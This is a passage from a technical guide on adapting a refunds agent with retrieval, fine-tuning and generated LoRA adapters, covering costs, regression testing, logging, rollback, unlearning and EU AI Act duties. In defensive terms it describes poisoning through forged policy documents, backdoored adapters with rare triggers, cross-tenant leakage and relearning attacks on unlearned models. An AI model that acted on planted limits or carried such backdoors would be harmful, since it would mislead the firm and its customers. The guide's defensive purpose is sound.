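Prompt caching narrows the difference. The provider saves the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, then reuses them for any later prompt that begins with exactly the same tokens. If h is the share of requests that can use the saved results, and d is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price, the bill is equivalent to

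requests × policy length × [(1 − h) + hd]

tokens at full price. With h = 0.95 and d = 0.1, the 2 billion tokens cost as much as 290 million, or $290 a day. The whole policy now costs only $90 a day more than uncached retrieval. (The discount here is an assumption, and a provider may also charge for saving the results.) Retrieved passages gain less from caching because different shoppers need different ones.

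The firm has to put the policy before the shopper's message so that the beginnings of the prompts match. When the limit changes, the new prompt no longer matches the saved one, so the model processes the new policy in full and caching can't leave the old $500 rule in effect.

Caching saves the model from rereading a long context, but it still generates text more slowly when the context is long. In *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, Morris (2025) reports that an eight-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip produced at most 10,000 tokens per second across all users when each had 1,000 tokens of context, and at most 130 when each had 128,000. These figures exclude the time taken to first read the context, so caching wouldn't close the gap.

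An adapter adds no policy tokens. Doc-to-LoRA would split this policy into three chunks, and its adapter for Gemma 2 2B would take up about 14.4 megabytes. Storage is trivial for two retailers, but adapters for 100,000 customers with policies of this length would take up 1.44 terabytes. The firm would also have to pay for servers to run the open model, even at night when few shoppers write in.

The saving is small next to the cost of mistakes. At 100,000 requests a day, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions. If each one cost the firm a dollar, it would lose $1,000, more than three times the $290 it saved on reading.

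### Training a model to use retrieved passages

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use search results instead of teaching it the facts. Zartis' *RAG vs Fine-Tuning* describes RAFT, a method whose training examples contain both relevant and irrelevant documents. The model learns to reason from the relevant ones and cite them. In the combination that failed in 2023, by contrast, the extra training was on the articles themselves.

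The refunds firm could vary the limit across training examples, with $100 in one prompt and $800 in another. No single memorised limit would fit all the examples, so the model would have to take the limit from the passage. Some examples should contain no limit and end in a handover to a human. If they ended in a payment, the model would learn to guess whenever the search failed.

The combined agent can still fail in the ways each method fails alone. A search can miss the policy, and the training can weaken refusals or older abilities. The training could also make a planted document more effective, because the model has learned to apply whatever limit it finds in the prompt.

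A looser version uses retrieved text as an example of good work. Trilogy AI's *The Limits of Fine-Tuning* describes a system for writing educational exercises in which the trained weights handle format and vocabulary, and retrieved examples set the standard for tone and quality. It argues that after even minor fine-tuning, a model needs context only to know how well to do the task. That may be true of exercises, but a refunds agent still needs the current refund limit and the shopper's order in its context.

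### Retrieving adapters instead of text

A firm with many adapters can search for the right one, much as it would search for a passage. In *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) propose a way to use a large library of existing adapters without their training data or any further training. The method factorises each adapter's weights in advance to extract an "arrow", a direction it compares with the model's activations to select adapters that fit the input. It can also be combined with ordinary text retrieval.

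A search for adapters can miss the right one, just as a search for text can, and the miss is harder to notice because the log contains a file name instead of a readable passage. Choosing a single adapter also fails when a question involves several documents. *Latent Merger* points out that attaching all the relevant adapters is not an efficient solution, because the memory they need and the size of the change to the model both grow with every document.

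Averaging adapters weakens what is specific to each one. *Latent Merger* compared adapters that the same method had produced for different passages. Adapters from ordinary training had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.03, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Averaging four would leave each at about a quarter of its strength. SHINE's adapters had a similarity of 0.888, so averaging four would keep the large part they share at full strength but reduce each document's distinctive part to about a quarter. The facts that distinguish North's price list from South's have to be in that part.

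### Skills in an adapter and facts in the prompt

The most natural division for the refunds agent is to put the checking procedure in an adapter and the $200 limit in a document, as suggested earlier. Keeping all the changeable facts in the prompt also avoids the trouble Qwen3-8B had combining facts from a SHINE adapter with facts from elsewhere. It reduces conflicts too, as long as the adapter's training examples don't contain an old limit.

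The firm could also supply the same document as both an adapter and text. *Internalizer* proposes using its adapters alone in a "speed mode" or together with the original text in an "accuracy mode". Accuracy mode loses the token savings, and every edit to the text requires a new adapter, or the two will no longer match. *Internalizer* describes its hypernetwork as a starting point and leaves measuring any gain on real tasks as the next step. There is not yet good evidence that adding the adapter would help enough to justify the extra work.

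### The argument for weights

Morris thinks developers rely too much on the context window. He accepts that copying everything into the prompt is an excellent start for a small collection, but industrial collections can run to billions of tokens. He also objects that general embeddings blur distinctions that matter to a particular business. If a store contains only Visa and Mastercard documents, the embeddings represent them all similarly, as text about credit cards, although a question about one company should never return a document about the other. Above all, he wants models that can answer questions whose answers are spread across many passages.

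Simply training on the documents doesn't achieve this. Morris's team trained a model on a financial report from the manufacturer 3M until its training loss reached zero, then asked for a poem about the company's 2025 financial year. The model wrote "The passage of a passage is a poem" and stopped. Morris's remedy is to generate many varied training texts from the documents and update only a small part of the model. This takes more computation at the start, in the hope of better answers that take less computation later.

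The case for retrieval is based partly on tests like those from 2023 and partly on convenience. An employee can correct or delete a document, and an auditor can read what the agent read. Morris's criticism also applies mainly to a single search. He agrees that an agent that searches repeatedly could in principle reason over a whole collection, though at a higher cost per request. He also admits that it is hard to build convincing tests that ordinary retrieval can't pass, so the advantage he expects from weights is still mostly a prediction.

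Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, would keep some knowledge in external memory and some in the model's weights. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Biderman compares external memory to sticky notes, which are useful to a person who also comes back the next day with some intuition about where to look. Lin argues that a model needs some facts in its weights because it can't reason far if it has to look up every basic fact. Biderman says that training on a team's documents can cut token use a hundredfold, but he cites no test to support the figure, and Engram sells this kind of training.

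Splitting the work makes sense for the refunds firm, but it would gain little from training a model on its documents because most of its questions depend on a few short rules. An assistant that has to connect information across thousands of internal reports could gain much more.

### Nace.AI's claims

Nace.AI, the company behind the hypernetwork scaling experiments, sells agents for audit, compliance and financial work. Its funding announcement, *Nace.AI Secures $21.5M to Build a Metamodel That Autonomously Runs Enterprise Workflows*, describes the company's business as a "90/10 model" in which software does 90% of the work and human experts do the last 10% as a final review. The announcement gives no error rate or review times.

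A late review can also miss a lot. XOOMAR reports that Deloitte Australia delivered a government report worth about A$440,000 with fabricated citations, after senior reviewers had checked its conclusions but not their sources. If an agent's work contains errors in unpredictable places, a reviewer may have to retrace most of it.

The claim that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper to run appears in coverage of Nace.AI but comes from the Nvidia researchers' paper. The figure compares the latency, energy and computation needed to run a model with 7 billion weights and one with 70 to 175 billion. Nobody measured it on Nace.AI's system, and it would apply equally to a small model with ordinary fine-tuning or retrieval. It also leaves out extra mistakes and retries. Most refunds take only a few steps, and XOOMAR reasonably concludes that for such tasks a generated specialist may offer little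 over a well-prompted frontier model.

### Which models a customer can change

Retrieval and checks in code work with any model the firm can send a prompt to, including the newest closed ones. The firm can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider offers that as a service. OpenAI has offered it for some models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which researchers fine-tuned in the safety experiments described earlier. But a provider that offers fine-tuning for one model may not offer it for the next, so the firm should confirm that it can fine-tune the exact model it wants before designing an agent that depends on it.

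A fine-tuning service doesn't normally give the access a hypernetwork needs, so generated adapters remain largely limited to open models. Biderman says Engram also needs direct access to the weights. Engram could work with the owner of a closed model, but open models are easiest.

The firm may not need to run its own training hardware. Morris points to Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that trains separate LoRA adapters for different users on a shared base model. Tinker helps with ordinary adapters but doesn't supply a hypernetwork.

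## How should an adapted agent be tested, released and withdrawn?

The refunds firm should retest its agent after any change that can affect an answer, including an edit to a document. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting after changes to the prompt, knowledge base, tools or model. One of its examples is checking that the agent correctly returns a newly added company policy.

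Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) warn in *Test Before You Deploy* that companies hosting language models update them without announcing a new version. A firm that rents its model should therefore rerun its tests on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing itself.

### What to test again

| What changed | What it can break | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| One document | Answers based on it, and searches that now rank it differently | The new rule, its exceptions, and whether the old version still appears |
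| Embedding model, passage splitting or ranking | Any search | All searches, including permissions |
| Fine-tuned weights or a trained adapter | Any behaviour | All five tests below |
| One generated adapter | Any behaviour while it is attached | The document's rules, then all five tests |
| Hypernetwork | Every adapter it generates from then on | All five tests, on adapters from many documents |
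| Base model | Everything, including whether old adapters still fit | Everything |

Security results for one base model don't reliably predict results for another. In tests by Li and colleagues, attack success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with its size.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite, a compact set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically after each change. It compares the new outputs with earlier ones and looks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal or leaked data. The wording can differ, so "Passing this to a colleague" and "I will escalate this" would both pass. Someone still has to update the expected answers when a rule changes. Otherwise, an agent that correctly escalates a $350 refund would fail a case written under the old $500 limit.

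### Five tests on two agents

The firm should run every test on the adapted agent and on the same agent with the unmodified base model. The prompt, tools and settings should be identical, so that any difference comes from the adaptation. (If only the document store has changed, the comparison is with the old store.)

Testing starts with the new behaviour, because the other tests don't matter if the adaptation hasn't worked. The firm can send the agent requests for $199, $200, $201 and $350, and one for two items at $175 each, then check what it pays. The base agent should get some of these wrong. If it gets them all right, either the adaptation is unnecessary or the test is too easy.

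The next tests should cover abilities the agent had before it was adapted, such as reading dates, answering delivery questions and calling a tool only when needed. These tests should require the agent to write replies and take actions, because multiple-choice questions can fail to detect forgetting.

The third test checks whether the agent refuses openly harmful requests and accepts ordinary ones, with the firm's documents in the prompt as they would be in use. The firm can check the tone of the replies at the same time. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, guidance from an open-source security community, warns that retrieval can make a model's answers more factual but less empathetic.

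The fourth test gives the agent conflicting instructions. A prompt might contain an old $500 limit while the adapter contains the $200 limit, or a shopper might claim that a manager has approved the refund. The firm has to decide beforehand which source the agent should follow.

Finally, a tester logs in as South and tries to get North's data, then does the reverse. The tester can first add an invented product to each price list, with an unusual price such as $417.23. If that price appears in the other retailer's session, data has leaked. If the base agent reveals it too, the adapter isn't the cause, and the engineers should check the search, the cache and the agent's memory. They should also repeat the test with many simultaneous requests, because a server might mix up adapters only when it is busy.

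An agent's average score can rise even as it gets much worse at one kind of case. Suppose that, across 1,000 old cases, the adapted agent passes 30 it used to fail and fails 20 it used to pass. Its average rises by one percentage point, but if all 20 new failures are among the 40 cases about gift cards, it now fails at least half of those. Like earlier researchers, *CASPER* (2026) argues that developers should judge regressions by "slices", groups of related cases on which a model is expected to do uniformly well or badly.

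It is also hard to predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparisons between the old and new models' probabilities worked better on harder maths and code. No signal worked best everywhere, so the firm has to run the cases on the new model.

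Chishti and Oyinloye propose release gates that block an update unless it meets standards set in advance. In their exploratory tests, checks for particular risks revealed regressions that did not show up in overall scores. For the refunds agent, one payment above the limit or one price shown to the wrong retailer should block the release, but a slightly less friendly tone might not.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

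Suppose the agent passes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An agent that completes 300 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, which at 100,000 requests a day means about 1,000 daily failures. Its actual rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, or 500 times a day, would still pass this test 22% of the time.

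For large n, the limit is roughly 3/n. To show that the agent fails at most ten times a day, the firm would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

These figures apply only to requests like the ones in the test. If all 300 test requests were for more than $200, and 5,000 such requests arrive each day, the limit is about 50 forbidden payments a day. Three hundred rewordings of one complaint would be much weaker evidence, because the runs aren't independent. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker, who searches for requests that make the agent fail.

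The firm could get more test cases by running the new agent on live requests for a day with its payments switched off, while the old agent continues to serve shoppers. Code can check 100,000 proposed payments against the limit, but people would have to judge a sample of the written replies. The firm could then give the new agent 1% of the traffic before switching all of it over.

### Adapters that first exist when the agent uses them

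This procedure assumes the firm has a finished agent to test. With a hypernetwork, the software may generate an adapter at the start of a session, or after a failed attempt as in vSFT, and use it a second later. Nobody has tested that particular adapter before it affects a payment.

One response is to test the hypernetwork on a sample of documents. If adapters from 300 randomly chosen policies all work, at most about 1% of adapters from similar policies are likely to be bad. This limit depends on the number of documents tested. Asking 30 questions about each of ten policies also gives 300 runs but tests only ten adapters, so even if all ten work, up to 26% of adapters could still be bad. A single bad adapter could mishandle every request from one retailer. Sampling also misses faults in adapters made from documents unlike those in the sample, such as an unusually dense price list or a policy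 with a forged sentence.

The software can instead check each adapter before loading it. This would catch an adapter that states the wrong limit or stops the agent from calling tools. But 300 test requests at two seconds each would take ten minutes if run one after another, while generating the adapter takes a fraction of a second. A check with 30 requests is faster, but even if all 30 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. The shorter check would probably also miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

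The check also needs correct answers. If a model writes the questions and answers from a source document that contains a forged $5,000 limit, that limit will appear in both the adapter and the answer key, and the adapter will pass. Rules that every adapter must follow, such as never paying above the approved limit, should therefore come from a separate record.

The strictest option is to allow only adapters that the firm has generated, tested and approved beforehand. An employee can read the source text, and engineers can run the full set of tests. However, the agent can then no longer adapt during a session, and the tests can still miss rare faults. An approved adapter can also become outdated, so the software should stop using it when its source document changes.

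For two retailers and occasional policy changes, pre-generated adapters are the best choice. When the limit drops, the agent can read the new policy in its prompt until the new adapter passes its tests. A company with 100,000 customers may have to combine sampling with a short check of each adapter, and rely more on limits in the payment code.

### Recording enough to reproduce an answer

If a shopper disputes a decision three weeks later, the firm needs to know exactly which agent made it. For each answer, the log should identify:

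- the base model and its exact version
- the adapter file, plus the hypernetwork version and adapter strength if a hypernetwork generated it
- the version of the source document used to generate or train the adapter
- the index version and the passages the search returned
- the full prompt, including the instructions and conversation
- the customer's identity, the model's settings and every tool result

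An adapter needs a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, as well as a name such as "refund policy adapter". If someone replaced the file and kept the name, the hash would reveal the replacement.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends recording where data came from and versioning datasets to detect tampering. OWASP's guidance on embeddings also recommends keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter, even after an incident. These logs may contain North's prices, so they need the same access restrictions as the price list.

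Even with all these records, rerunning the agent may give a different answer. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that a language model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Tools may also return different data, and retries can change the number of steps.

*Chronicle* therefore saves the results of model and tool calls and plays them back. In a small benchmark of six recorded failures, full playback reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling the model. An engineer can also run new code for selected steps and take the other results from the recording, to check whether a fix would have prevented the failure. A recording can't show how a new adapter would respond, so to test one the firm would have to run the model again, preferably many times.

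### Rolling back and deleting

Rolling back to an earlier version after something goes wrong is quick if the firm has kept the old adapter or index, but the old parts must work together. If an engineer restores last month's index to fix a search fault, the $500 policy may come back, along with documents that North has since asked the firm to erase. The firm should keep a list of deletions and reapply it after every restore.

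Each method requires different steps to delete data permanently. With retrieval, the firm deletes the document, its passages and embeddings, and any copies in caches, agent memories, logs and backups. It can then search for the deleted text to check that no copies remain. In its guidance on poisoning, OWASP suggests keeping user-supplied information in a vector database (a store of embeddings) so that the firm can change it without retraining the model.

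The firm deletes a generated adapter together with its source text, because otherwise an automatic job may generate the adapter again. If other information in the document should remain, the firm generates a new adapter from the edited text and tests it. Deleting an adapter doesn't remove anything from the hypernetwork, so if the firm trained the hypernetwork on North's documents, it may have to retrain that too.

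With fine-tuning, deletion is easy only if the data went into a separate adapter. If the firm trained one set of weights on both retailers' records, it has to retrain from the base model without North's records. That takes time and another full round of tests, so researchers have looked for a shortcut.

### Does unlearning remove information?

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave much like one retrained from scratch without certain data (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026). A common method is to train the model further so that the unwanted answers become less likely. The agent could then stop giving North's prices while its weights still contain much of what it learned about them.

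Researchers test whether unlearned knowledge can return by training the model a little more and measuring how much it recovers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran this test on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. A modest amount of training raised accuracy on those subjects by 27 percentage points for the unlearning method RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. The paper also distinguishes real resistance to relearning from cases where unlearning has damaged the whole model.

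Newer methods hide the answers better but still have this weakness. *BLADE* (2026) tested eight methods on facts about invented authors. In one test, a judge model scored BLADE's remaining leakage at 0.01, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for the other seven. But the forgotten knowledge came back after one pass of training on the deleted facts.

That test is harsh, because training on the facts would teach them even to a model that had never known them. A fairer test compares the model with one retrained without the data, as *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did. Models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly regained the deleted knowledge. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining did.

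*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that even harmless training data can restore forgotten content. This is more worrying for the refunds firm, since its next routine fine-tuning run could accidentally bring back North's prices. The firm would have to repeat its deletion tests after every later training run.

Unlearning can also reveal what the firm deleted. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the model's outputs to find unusual behaviour around a forgotten subject. For example, if the agent answers normally about every coffee machine except one, a buyer at South might infer that North had a special deal on that machine. The attack may fail against unlearning methods that leave a weaker pattern in the outputs.

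None of these tests used price lists, and better methods may appear. For now, unlearning can make an unwanted answer less likely, but it is weak evidence that the data has been deleted. A firm that expects to delete a customer's data should keep it out of shared weights from the start.

### Official guidance

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), data and model poisoning moved from fourth to fifth place and now includes tampering with fine-tuning. The entry on embeddings moved from eighth to ninth and kept the same scope. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the supply-chain entry covers third-party adapters. It adds that one customer may be able to infer things about another's documents in a shared store despite login controls.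 The firm's North and South test should therefore check for indirect clues as well as copied prices.

OWASP based the new ranking partly on 7,714 recorded incidents, though a vote by practitioners still counts for three-quarters of it. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Invicti quotes the new edition's advice to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage instead, as the refund cap in the payment code does. The 2025 entries on poisoning and embeddings don't cover adapters that a hypernetwork generates on demand, so the firm has to devise its own checks for them.

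In the European Union, a firm that adapts a model may also take on the legal duties of the model's provider. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines explains that a firm modifying a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, its documentation needs to cover only the changes and the new training data.

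If the firm can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on ten million tokens would therefore take about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the lower threshold.

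Training a hypernetwork comes closer to that threshold. Doc-to-LoRA's training took 3.5 million GPU-seconds. At a chip's maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is at most 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about a tenth of the threshold. The FAQ doesn't mention hypernetworks, so it's unclear whether training one would count as modifying the base model.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the FAQ, enforcement with fines starts on 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer answers from the Commission's AI Office, which also considers who has operational control of a modified model. The office expects to use formal powers mainly when discussions with a company fail.

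Data-protection duties still apply below the threshold, because the guidelines cover only the AI Act. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a smaller modification complies with the Act. If the refunds firm has a contract with the model's supplier, the contract should specify who is responsible. A firm that downloads an open model may have nobody to negotiate with.
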